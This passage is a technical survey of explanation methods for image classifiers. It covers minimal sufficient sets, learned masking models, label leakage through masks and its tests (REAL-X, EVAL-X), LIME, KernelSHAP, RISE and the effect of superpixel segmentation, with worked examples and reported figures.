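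It is unclear how much a minimal set explains. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows minimal sets for a photograph of an ibex, computed with four different replacement values. The classifier labels all four masked images "ibex", but none of the sets contains any part of the animal. A fifth set, computed with the paper's own method of switching off parts of the network instead of filling in pixels, does overlap with the ibex. Chanchal and colleagues accept that a minimal set need not make sense to a person, since its purpose is to show what the classifier accepts as a member of the class. But a set that misses the animal may depend heavily on the replacement around it, in which case the replacement is part of the explanation too.

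They tested this by pasting the sets into other images. Even when the sets came from their own method and had kept at least 90% of the original confidence, the classifier predicted the sets' original label for only about 20% of photographs of other classes. This is partly because those photographs contain evidence for their own labels, which the pasted pixels have to outweigh.

*MiSS* (2026) applies the idea to three-dimensional point clouds and states the conditions for its guarantee of minimality. The guarantee holds for one input, one way of dividing it into parts, one replacement and one threshold, and it assumes that adding parts to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. The older notion from logic is much stricter, because the chosen features must force the prediction whatever values the others take. A small set of pixels would rarely do this for an image classifier, since the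 remaining pixels could show a large, obvious object of another class.

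## Can a second network learn to produce the masks?

Learning a mask by gradient descent takes hundreds of steps for each image. A masking model is a second network that takes any image and outputs a mask in one pass. It trains on many images, with the classifier's scores as the training signal.

Besides being faster than a separate search for each image, a masking model may help avoid artefacts. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, argue that a search on one image overfits the mask to that image. The search then needs a strong smoothness penalty to prevent artefacts, which makes the masks blurry. A masking model uses the same weights for every image, so it can't easily tailor an artefact to each one, although Dabkowski and Gal accept that in theory it could learn to.

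### A masking model with a class selector

Dabkowski and Gal call the target of the preservation game the smallest sufficient region, and the target of the deletion game the smallest destroying region. In a photograph of seals, the sufficient region showed little more than parts of one seal's face, including its whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident from this region alone, though a person would struggle to recognise the animal. The destroying region was much larger.

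They want a single mask that works as both, so their loss has four terms:

$$L(m) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{AV}(m) - \log f_c(\Phi(x; m)) + \lambda_3\, f_c(\Phi(x; \mathbf{1} - m))^{\lambda_4}$$

TV is the total variation of the mask, AV is its average value, and $f_c$ is the softmax probability of the class. The third term is small when the kept region scores high, and the fourth is small when the rest of the image scores low. For ImageNet the values were $\lambda_1 = 10$, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-3}$, $\lambda_3 = 5$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.3$. The exponent $\lambda_4$ increases the penalty when the rest of the image still gives the class a small probability. A remaining probability of 1% adds about 1.26 to the loss, compared with 0.05 without the exponent.

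In the two-bird image, the last two terms add up to about 2.1 if the mask keeps both birds and about 4.9 if it keeps only one. They also add up to 2.1 if the mask keeps the whole image, so only the area term penalises keeping the background.

The masking model is a U-Net, a network that reduces an image to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges the grid, bringing back finer detail at each step. The reducing half is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with fixed weights. The model also receives a class selector, which specifies the class to explain. It compares a learned vector for that class with the features at every location of the coarse grid and weakens the features that don't match.

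At first, the model did not use the selector, because training always supplied the correct class and masking the most prominent object was good enough. Dabkowski and Gal supplied a false class 30% of the time and applied only the area penalty in those cases, so the model could reduce its loss only by outputting an empty mask, which required it to use the selector. They also switched the replacement at random between a strong blur and a noisy flat colour so that the model could not adapt to either.

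They trained one masking model for each of three classifiers, on 250,000 ImageNet photographs. Each model can process more than 100 images a second on a standard graphics card. To test how well the masks located objects, they gave the model the correct class, drew the tightest box around the mask and compared it with boxes drawn by people. The error was 36.7% for the ResNet-50 classifier, 36.9% for GoogLeNet and 39.8% for AlexNet, an older and weaker network. For GoogLeNet, Fong and Vedaldi's masks had an error of 43.1%, and a box covering the central half of every photograph had an error of 46.3%.

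These are good results for a model trained without labelled boxes, but they measure how well it finds objects. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, which might mean that the two classifiers rely on the same regions, or that the pre-trained network inside every masking model located the objects by itself. Dabkowski and Gal partly addressed this by training another masking model from random weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. Its masks still showed recognisable objects, so clear masks don't require a pre-trained network. But a network that starts from random weights can also learn to find objects, and Dabkowski and Gal left the study of their model's own biases to future work.

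### Which ingredients matter

In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) varied one design choice at a time. Their masking model has just two convolutional layers. It takes the classifier's internal activations as input instead of the photograph, and it receives no class label.

Three choices improved localisation. The first was to use both games, but change the deletion game so that the masking model makes the classifier's output on the remaining image as uncertain as possible, instead of just lowering one class. The second was to use only the classifier's later layers as input to the masking model. With a fixed classifier, the localisation error was 36.1% for a model that used the last two of five blocks and 48.2% for one that used only the first. The third was to keep training the classifier on masked images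 while the masking model learned, which lowered the error from 35.7% to 33.4% in one comparison. Filling the removed regions with generated content, or forcing the mask to be strictly 0 or 1, did not greatly improve localisation.

The third choice changes what the mask explains, because the masking model trains against a pool of 30 versions of the classifier, saved at different times, instead of just one. Phang and colleagues point out that its masks mark regions that some classifier might use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one. The localisation score therefore improved because the masks were less closely tied to the classifier that someone wanted to explain.

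Training also needed little data. When trained on 10 photographs from each of the 1,000 classes, the model had an error of 38.5%, 0.7 points higher than when trained on the full dataset for the same short time. The fully trained model had an error of 35.8%. Training on 10 photographs from every class worked better than training on 125 from each of 100 classes.

### A mask for every class

In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) removed the class selector. Their masking model, the Explainer, outputs a separate mask for every class in one pass. During training, they merge the masks of all classes present in the photograph by taking the largest value at each pixel. The loss rewards correct classification of the part this merged mask keeps and uncertain output on the rest. It also penalises the area of the masks for absent classes, which serves the same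 purpose as Dabkowski and Gal's false labels. Another term, adapted from the sorting loss of Fong and colleagues, sets a minimum and a maximum area.

The supplement to *What You See is What You Classify* reports that the Explainer took 8 seconds for 210 photographs from VOC-2007, a dataset with 20 classes. Grad-CAM took 11 seconds, iGOS++ almost three hours, and extremal perturbations almost six. Training the Explainer took up to 12 hours. Extremal perturbations take about 100 seconds per photograph, so even with 12 hours of training, the Explainer takes less time in total for more than about 420 photographs.

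The masks distinguish between classes. On photographs of cats, the VGG-16 classifier gave "cat" an average probability of 72.8% for the whole image, 60.6% with the cat mask and 6.3% with the dog mask. With Grad-CAM's cat and dog masks, the averages were 43.7% and 9.0%. Stalder and colleagues also trained their own architecture with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, and the average for "cat" was still 59.2% with the resulting dog mask.

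The Explainer's masks had the highest pixel accuracy on VOC-2007 when compared with hand-drawn outlines, at 74.6% for VGG-16. On COCO-2014, a larger dataset, they reached 69.9%. A completely empty mask scored 70.4% there, because most pixels are background. For ResNet-50 on COCO, Grad-CAM and iGOS++ were more accurate than the Explainer.

In a photograph with no bottle, the Explainer produced a substantial mask for "bottle", and the classifier gave "bottle" a probability of over 60%. This supports the claim that the masks follow the classifier. But in a few other photographs, the strongest mask belonged to a class that the classifier did not rank first. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the Explainer may have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier does. If so, those masks show what the Explainer recognised and are wrong as explanations of the classifier.

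### How a mask can carry the label

A masking model that can recognise the class can also encode it in which parts of the image it keeps. Suppose every image has four patches. Patch A shows either a cat or a dog, equally often, and B, C and D show background unrelated to the animal. A masking model takes the whole image and selects which patches to keep. A second network, the predictor, receives only the masked image and predicts the animal. The two train together, with a small penalty for each patch kept.

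| Masking rule | Average patches kept | Accuracy of the predictor trained with it | Accuracy from the contents of the kept patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| always keep A | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| keep B for a cat, C for a dog | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| keep nothing for a cat, B for a dog | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |

Under the second rule, the predictor only has to learn that a visible B means "cat" and a visible C means "dog". The third rule has a lower training loss than showing the animal, so training favours it, even though the mask never reveals the evidence.

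In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this. If the image fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution under joint training keeps at most one feature. They then tested L2X, a published method of this kind, on the MNIST handwritten digits. L2X kept one pixel out of 784, and its predictor classified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

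A mask can also omit evidence whose only role is to determine which other evidence matters. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal value means that heart imaging is informative, while a normal value may make a chest X-ray more useful. Selecting the heart imaging already reveals that troponin was abnormal, so the mask can leave out the troponin value. In artificial data with such a feature, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

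### Tests and remedies for encoded labels

Their remedy, REAL-X, prevents the predictor from learning the code by training it on random masks, in which each feature has an even chance of being kept. The masking model's selections are used only to train the masking model itself. EVAL-X is a test that uses a separate network, also trained on random masks. In the four-patch example, B would appear equally often with cats and dogs in that network's training data, so the network would be 50% accurate from B alone.

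Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X on MNIST fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about chance for ten digits, while that of REAL-X fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. The L2X figure may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a random mask keeps around 392 pixels and EVAL-X almost never trained on masks that keep only one. Still, the value of a single pixel could hardly identify a digit 96% of the time. Two radiologists also ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

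An older test, ROAR, trains a new classifier on the masked images. Jethani and colleagues object that this classifier can learn the code as easily as the original predictor did.

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) say that an explanation encodes the label if its choice of features still carries information about the label once the values of those features are known. They prove that neither ROAR nor EVAL-X always ranks explanations without encoding above those with it, and propose a score that does, called STRIPE-X.

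A change to the four-patch example shows how EVAL-X can rank a rule that encodes the label above one that doesn't. Suppose the contents of B or C alone now allow 70% accuracy, and those of D allow 60%. The rule that keeps B for cats and C for dogs still encodes the label, but it scores 70% under EVAL-X, while a rule that always keeps D encodes nothing and scores 60%. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a similar result for film reviews. Ten-word explanations reached 83.7% under EVAL-X, although they were built from the statistical association of words with labels and the predicted label, which was the model's only contribution.

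The proof about joint training does not cover Dabkowski and Gal's model or the Explainer, because their classifiers are frozen and can't learn a new code. Jethani and colleagues instead criticise Dabkowski and Gal's model for giving the classifier masked images, which are outside the distribution it was trained on. A frozen classifier may still respond to outlines, and a masking model that recognises a cat could keep a cat-shaped region whose outline contributes to the score.

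Dabkowski and Gal have some evidence against this. They cropped each photograph to the tightest rectangle around the mask, which removes the mask's outline, then enlarged the crop and classified it. Their score is the logarithm of the fraction of the image that the crop covers, minus the logarithm of the class probability, so lower is better. The masking model got 0.318, against 0.451 for gradient maps and 0.284 for boxes drawn by people. The crop therefore contained enough evidence without the outline. But a model that found the object would also score well, even if it ignored what the classifier relied on.

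Training the classifier alongside the masking model reintroduces the original danger. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that their continually trained classifier can learn to classify from "masked-out evidence". Formby and colleagues apply a classification loss to a ResNet-18's predictions for both the masked and the unmasked image. The loss on the unmasked image would have no effect if the classifier were frozen, so this one is presumably trained too. They also penalise differences between the internal representations of the two images, which might make a code harder to use because the masked image has to resemble the original in more than its label.

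### Matching the activations

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, apply a similar penalty with a frozen classifier. If $\phi_\ell(x)$ is the output of layer $\ell$ for image $x$, and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs, the penalty is

$$\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, d\big(\phi_\ell(x),\, \phi_\ell(m \odot x)\big)$$

where $m \odot x$ is the masked image and $\alpha_\ell$ is the weight of each layer. Other terms preserve the label and the full list of class probabilities, and push the mask to be small, smooth and strictly 0 or 1. A last term requires the label to survive when random noise fills the removed region. This makes it harder for the mask to depend on one particular background.

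A small network produces the mask, but it trains from scratch for each image, which takes seconds. The method is therefore closer to per-image optimisation than to a masking model that can explain a new image in one pass.

The first paper shows results for a ResNet-18 on example ImageNet photographs and reports no benchmark scores. The follow-up, *EXP-CAM* (2025), adds four other ImageNet classifiers, including a vision transformer, as well as a small network for MNIST. For a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss mountain dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels. On MNIST the masks kept 1–2%, or roughly 8 to 16 pixels.

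The masks do not always replicate the classifier's behaviour, although Suhail and colleagues claim that they are guaranteed to. In one of their own examples, the mask raised the probability for the Entlebucher from 0.26 to 0.53, so the masked image kept the label but not the output. They also chose different penalty weights for different photographs. In the comparison with Grad-CAM, the weight on area ranged from 5.3 for a jackfruit to 80 for a window shade, which makes it hard to tell how much of a mask's size is due to the classifier rather than the weight.

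## How does a local surrogate model explain one prediction?

A local surrogate model is fitted to the classifier's scores on altered copies of a photograph. It gives each patch of the photograph its own number, whereas a learned mask marks a region. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), for text, tables and images.

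### LIME step by step

LIME first divides the photograph into superpixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels that are close in both colour and position. In the ImageNet experiments in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), quickshift produced about 60 superpixels per photograph on average.

LIME then makes altered copies of the image, 1,000 by default. In each copy, it keeps each superpixel with probability one half and otherwise paints it over with its own average colour. A list of ones and zeros, $z_i$, records which superpixels copy $i$ keeps. The classifier then gives each copy a score $y_i$, usually the probability of the class in question.

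Copies that resemble the original photograph count for more in the fit. LIME measures the cosine distance $d_i$ between $z_i$ and a list of all ones, and turns it into a weight:

$$\pi_i = e^{-d_i^2 / (2\nu^2)}$$

The width $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. If a copy keeps a fraction $q$ of the superpixels, its cosine distance is $1 - \sqrt{q}$. A copy that keeps 90% of the superpixels has a weight of about 0.98, one that keeps half has about 0.50, and one that keeps 10% has about 0.02.

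LIME then fits a linear model by weighted least squares:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j} \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|^2$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the amount that superpixel $j$ adds to the predicted score when it is present. If $\beta_j$ is negative, the superpixel is evidence against the class. The last term penalises large coefficients, but with $\lambda = 1$ and 1,000 copies it has little effect. LIME then shows the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five, or colours every superpixel in the photograph by its coefficient.

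The 2016 paper differs from this default in some details. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the missing superpixels and drew the number kept in each copy at random, so nearly intact and nearly empty copies were as common as half-empty ones. They then chose $K$ superpixels with the lasso (a regression that sets most coefficients to zero) and refitted the model on those alone. They used $K = 10$ to explain the top three classes that Google's Inception network gave for one photograph, and each explanation took about 10 minutes.

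The default version flips a fair coin to decide whether a copy keeps each superpixel. With 60 superpixels, the chance that a copy keeps at least 90% of them is about 1 in 20 billion. Practically every copy keeps about half of the photograph, so the copies get similar weights. The default version is "local" in that it only uses pieces of this photograph, but it almost never tests small changes to it.

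### Fitting the two-bird image

The two-bird image, where bird A or bird B alone keeps the score high, has only 16 subsets of patches, so sampling is unnecessary. With equal weights, the coefficient of A is the average score of the eight copies that keep A minus the average of the eight that don't, or $0.89 - 0.465 = 0.425$. B also gets 0.425, C and D get 0, and the intercept is 0.2525. The fit gives both birds large coefficients, whereas removing one patch at a time gave each only 0.02.

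| Birds left in the image | "Bird" score | Score predicted by the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | 0.90 | 1.1025 |
| only A, or only B | 0.88 | 0.6775 |
| neither | 0.05 | 0.2525 |

The prediction is wrong by 0.2025 in every row, and for the intact image it is not a valid probability. A linear model adds the same amount for bird A whether or not bird B is present, so it cannot represent that either bird alone is enough.

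Suppose a second classifier needs both birds. It gives the image 0.90 with both, 0.07 with one and 0.05 with neither. The equal-weight coefficients are again 0.425, 0.425, 0 and 0, so the two maps are identical even though one classifier needs only one bird and the other needs both. The surrogates differ only in their intercepts, which the maps don't show.

LIME's default weights change the first classifier's coefficients to about 0.27 for each bird and about −0.01 for each background patch, even though the classifier ignores the background. With a much smaller width, only the intact image and the copies missing a single patch would count, and each bird's coefficient would fall to 0.02, the same as in an occlusion map. What the coefficients mean therefore depends on the width, and no property of the classifier determines the right width.

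Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not be faithful if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the photograph. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it with the explanation. A common measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scores that the linear model reproduces. It is 0.69 for the equal-weight fit to the two birds. A low $R^2$ is a good reason to distrust the explanation, though a high one doesn't by itself prove it right. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that switching superpixels on and off can't reveal every kind of evidence. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, the presence or absence of any one patch explains very little.

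### What the coefficients converge to

Two runs of LIME give different coefficients because the copies are random. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows, and derived a formula for those values. Their guarantee has little bearing on ordinary use, because the number of copies it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, multiplied by $e^{4/\nu^2}$. At the default width, that factor alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. They acknowledge that the bound is poor when there are many superpixels or the width is small.

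The formula for the limit is more useful. For a very large width, where all copies count equally, it becomes

$$\beta_j = 2\big( \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)] \big)$$

where $x$ is a random altered copy and $f$ is the class score. The coefficient is twice the difference between the average score when superpixel $j$ is present and the average score overall. For bird A, that is $2 \times (0.89 - 0.6775) = 0.425$. At any width, the limit is also linear in the classifier, so if a classifier's score is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of their explanations.

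Garreau and Mardaoui then worked out the limit for classifiers simple enough that the right answer is obvious. The first, a shape detector, outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. With black as the replacement colour, a superpixel that contains the whole shape gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape crosses $p$ superpixels, each of them gets about $1/2^{p-1}$ when the width is large. Runs of LIME on handwritten digits matched these values closely.

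They describe the second case as dividing the importance evenly, but most of the importance disappears when $p$ is large. With two superpixels, each gets a coefficient of 0.5 and the total is 1. With five, each gets 0.0625 and the total is about 0.31. The detector and the photograph are the same in both, so the drop comes only from where the segmentation cuts the shape. A superpixel that contains one pixel of the shape also gets the same coefficient as one that contains nearly all of it.

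For a linear classifier with a weight $\lambda_u$ for each pixel, the limit at any width is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u \,(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the superpixel, $\xi$ is the photograph and $\bar{\xi}$ is the replacement. This is the gradient multiplied by the change that removal makes, which is a sensible measure of each superpixel's contribution. It can still be misleading with LIME's default replacement. If the classifier gives the same weight to every pixel in a superpixel, it responds to that patch's average brightness. Painting the patch with its average colour leaves that brightness unchanged, so the coefficient is exactly zero however large the weight.

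Deep networks are not linear, but Garreau and Mardaoui thought the same formula might hold approximately if they averaged the gradient along a straight path from the photograph to the replacement. Multiplying that average by the difference between the two images gives integrated gradients, another explanation method. They added up the integrated gradients in each superpixel and used the Jaccard index to compare the five highest-scoring superpixels with LIME's. This index is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

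On 1,000 tiny CIFAR-10 images, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it ranged from 0.43 for MobileNetV2 to 0.35 for InceptionV3, compared with about 0.05 for a random list. The two lists for a large network therefore share roughly two or three superpixels out of five, and the coefficients differ considerably. The methods measure related things, but they don't agree closely enough for one to replace the other. The link also depends on the model being smooth. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has a gradient of zero everywhere, so integrated gradients are zero while LIME's coefficients need not be.

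### KernelSHAP and Shapley values

The weights in LIME are a matter of judgement. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values when given a different set of weights. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players.

One way to compute them is to add the superpixels to an empty image one at a time, in random order, and average how much the score changes when each one arrives. In the two-bird image, bird A raises the score by 0.83 if it arrives before B and by 0.02 if it arrives after. Both orders are equally likely, so its Shapley value is 0.425. In general, for $M$ superpixels,

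$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!} \big[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \big]$$

where $f(S)$ is the score with only the superpixels in $S$ present. For Gu and Tresp's classifier that outputs the largest of its three inputs, where one-at-a-time removal gave only zeros, the Shapley values on the input $(1, 1, 0)$ are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with zero as the replacement.

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values by showing that they are the only additive explanation with three properties. Local accuracy means that the intercept and the coefficients add up to the score of the intact image. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets a coefficient of zero. Consistency means that if a classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's coefficient does not fall. The equal-weight fit to the two birds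 violates local accuracy, since it predicts 1.1025 for an image that scores 0.90.

Their method, KernelSHAP, gives a copy that keeps $s$ of the $M$ superpixels the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M - s)}$$

With four patches, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.25 to each copy that keeps one or three patches and 0.125 to each copy that keeps two. It gives infinite weight to the empty image and the intact image, so the surrogate must match the classifier's scores for both exactly. LIME gives the empty image almost no weight.

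To see why these weights yield Shapley values, compare two superpixels $i$ and $j$. If the weights depend only on how many superpixels a copy keeps, the conditions for the best fit reduce to

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{\sum_T \pi(|T|+1)\,\big[ f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T \cup \{j\}) \big]}{\sum_T \pi(|T|+1)}$$

where $T$ runs over the subsets that contain neither. The difference between two coefficients is thus an average of what happens when one superpixel takes the other's place. Shapley values satisfy the same equation with weights proportional to $|T|!\,(M-|T|-2)!$, and substituting $s = |T|+1$ into the KernelSHAP formula gives exactly that. This fixes all the differences, and the requirement to match the empty and intact images fixes the total.

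KernelSHAP again gives birds A and B coefficients of 0.425 each, and C and D coefficients of 0. The intercept is now 0.05, so the surrogate matches the classifier exactly when both birds are present or neither is. It is still wrong when only one bird is present, predicting 0.475 when the true score is 0.88. KernelSHAP also gives the same intercept and coefficients for the second classifier, which needs both birds.

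Shapley values agree with equal-weight LIME here only because just two patches matter. For the shape detector, Shapley values give $1/p$ to each of the $p$ superpixels that the shape crosses, so the total is always 1. With five superpixels, each gets 0.2, compared with 0.0625 under equal-weight LIME. The constant total makes maps from different segmentations easier to compare, although each superpixel's value still depends on how many the shape crosses.

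The exact regression requires the scores of all $2^M$ copies, which is too many for an image with dozens of superpixels, so KernelSHAP samples them. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the classifier's expected output given the features in $S$, which is hard to compute for photographs. If the features are independent and the model is linear, they can replace the missing features with one average value, which is equivalent to what LIME does. The theorem guarantees the three properties for any replacement, even an unreasonable one.

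### Random masks and trained estimators

RISE, or Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, leaves out the regression. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average score over random masks $m$ that keep it:

$$S(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[ f(x \odot m) \mid m(u) = 1 \big]$$

To estimate this, Petsiuk and colleagues multiply each mask by the score of the image it produces, add up the results, and divide by the number of masks times the average mask value. Tossing a coin for every pixel would create fine patterns that could mislead the classifier and would require far more samples. They therefore toss a coin for each cell of a small grid, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph, and shift it by a random amount. The enlarged mask has values between 0 and 1, so, as Covert and colleagues note, the estimate is no longer exactly an average over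 masks that keep the pixel.

A ResNet-50 classifier predicted both "sheep" and "cow" for a photograph of several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, but the map only shows which sheep raised the "cow" score.

They object that LIME's superpixels may not match the regions a classifier uses. The limit formula above supports the view that segmentation is the main difference between the methods. If both used the same patches, fair coins and equal weights, LIME's coefficient would be twice the RISE value minus twice the average score, so both would rank the patches in the same order. The scales differ, however:

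| Method | Each bird | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|
| removing one patch at a time | 0.02 | 0 |
| LIME, default weights | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.425 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.425 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.89 | 0.68 |

RISE gives the background 0.68 because the average includes all the copies in which a bird happens to be visible. Only the difference from other locations is informative, so a score of 0.68 does not show that the background matters.

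Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey local additive feature attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They conclude that all of these methods make assumptions, and that a study should report its assumptions along with the heatmap. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

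Trained estimators avoid sampling separately for each photograph. FastSHAP, for example, trains a network to output approximate Shapley values for any image in one pass. The training loss is the KernelSHAP regression error, averaged over many images and random subsets, so training doesn't require the true values. As with a masking model, most of the computation moves to training, and a map may reflect the estimator's mistakes as well as the classifier's behaviour.

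### Why repeated runs disagree

The classifier in the two-bird example always gives the same copy the same score, but LIME's coefficients would still vary between runs if it sampled the copies, because whatever the linear model can't represent acts like noise. If the copies have equal weights and the linear model is off by 0.2025 on each one, the standard error of each coefficient is about $0.405/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.04 for 100 copies and 0.013 for 1,000. These errors are small next to a coefficient of 0.425. But in a photograph with 100 superpixels, many coefficients may be smaller than 0.01, and sampling error of that size would change their order from run to run.

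Small superpixels cause a second problem. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* with a photograph that a ResNet-50 labelled "hyena" with a probability of 99.46%. They divided the photograph into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels and drew 1,000 copies each time. As the number of superpixels grew, the scores of the copies bunched together and the coefficients became small and nearly equal. This again happens because almost every copy keeps about half of the superpixels. If the classifier gives nearly all such copies a low score, the regression has little variation to explain.

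Rashid and colleagues also point out that LIME samples most heavily where the Shapley formula puts the least weight. Their remedy, stratified sampling, draws a new probability $q$ between 0 and 1 for each copy and keeps each superpixel with that probability. Every number of kept superpixels, from none to all $k$, then becomes equally likely. To avoid biasing the fit, they multiply the weight of a copy that keeps $i$ superpixels by

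$$\mathrm{adj}(i) = \frac{(k+1)\binom{k}{i}}{2^k}$$

On 150 ImageNet photographs, with 10 runs per setting, the copies' scores covered a wider range, the coefficients differed more from one another, and the average $R^2$ was higher. For the hyena, the map marked a similar spot with all four segmentations.

These results are hard to interpret because the adjustment largely undoes the sampling. With 50 superpixels, it multiplies the weight of a copy that keeps 45 of them by about $10^{-7}$, so the nearly intact copies that the method was meant to include have almost no influence. With 200 superpixels, the usual formula for weighted samples gives 1,000 copies an effective sample size of only about 125. A regression with fewer effective samples than coefficients can fit noise, which would also raise $R^2$ and make the coefficients more varied. Noise alone wouldn't explain why the same part of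 the hyena photograph stood out each time, but Rashid and colleagues didn't test whether removing the marked regions lowers the score. Giving every number of kept superpixels the same total weight would preserve the influence of the nearly intact copies, an option that Rashid and colleagues mention but leave for later work.

### The choice of superpixels

The surrogate's coefficients can refer only to the segments into which the image is divided, and superpixel algorithms draw those segments without identifying objects. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) gives examples in which one superpixel covers parts of different objects, especially where objects overlap and in medical images. Zebra stripes and image noise can also disrupt the boundaries. The LIMEcraft tool lets a user outline an object or upload a mask, then segments the inside and the outside separately. This makes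 the segments meaningful to the user, but it also brings the user's idea of what should matter into the explanation.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on scanned pages. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 document images in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared quickshift and SLIC, another superpixel algorithm, with regular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text. In the table, consistency is the rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page. Insertion is the score used for iGOS++, but calculated with regions instead of pixels. Deletion is the average class probability as regions are removed from most to least important.

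| Segmentation | Consistency | $R^2$ | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

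A plain 4 by 4 grid was the most consistent, even though it doesn't follow the content of the page. Consistency fell steadily as Telnoff and colleagues made the grid finer, so it seems to depend largely on the number of regions. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 8,000 also helped, but segmentations with many regions needed far more of them. The text boxes did better than the grid on insertion and deletion, which suggests that matching the structure of the document also helps. The exact figures may not hold for LIME's default settings, because these tests used a black replacement and Euclidean distance.

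Segmentation can also hide a shortcut that the classifier uses. According to earlier research that Telnoff and colleagues cite, many RVL-CDIP pages carry identification codes that reveal their category, and covering the codes lowers classifiers' accuracy. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC ranked the code among its top five regions only five times, and the code's average rank on the other 10 was about 39. SLIC tends to merge a small code with the surrounding blank paper or split it between several superpixels, so someone who checked the classifier with SLIC could easily have missed the problem. However, LIME with text boxes can't give any weight to ruled lines or margins.

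### How many queries are enough?

Finer superpixels would locate evidence more precisely, but they also give the same number of queries more to determine. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat this as a problem of communication. The explanation is a message, and each query to the classifier conveys a limited amount of information about it. If $k$ of $d$ superpixels matter and every choice is equally likely, identifying them takes $\log_2 \binom{d}{k}$ bits. If a query supplies at most $C$ bits, the number of queries $T$ must satisfy

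$$T \geq \frac{1}{C} \log_2 \binom{d}{k}$$

Finding five relevant superpixels among 60 takes about 22 bits of information, and finding five among 200 takes about 31. If each query supplied at most half a bit, these searches would need at least 45 and 63 queries respectively. Estimating a coefficient for every superpixel takes more queries, and their number grows in proportion to the number of superpixels, $d$. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that when the number of queries is below the limit, the probability of error approaches one for any method, however much computation it uses.

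They tested practical methods with artificial scoring functions instead of trained classifiers. In the smallest test, 2 of 12 features mattered. An exhaustive search over all 66 pairs began to succeed at a number of queries close to the theoretical limit, while the lasso needed more queries and ordinary least squares needed even more. In another test, the function summed the brightness of an astronaut's face in a photograph and added random noise. With 300 queries, the recovered map matched the face well for small numbers of superpixels. The match worsened quickly beyond about 150 superpixels and collapsed at around 300.

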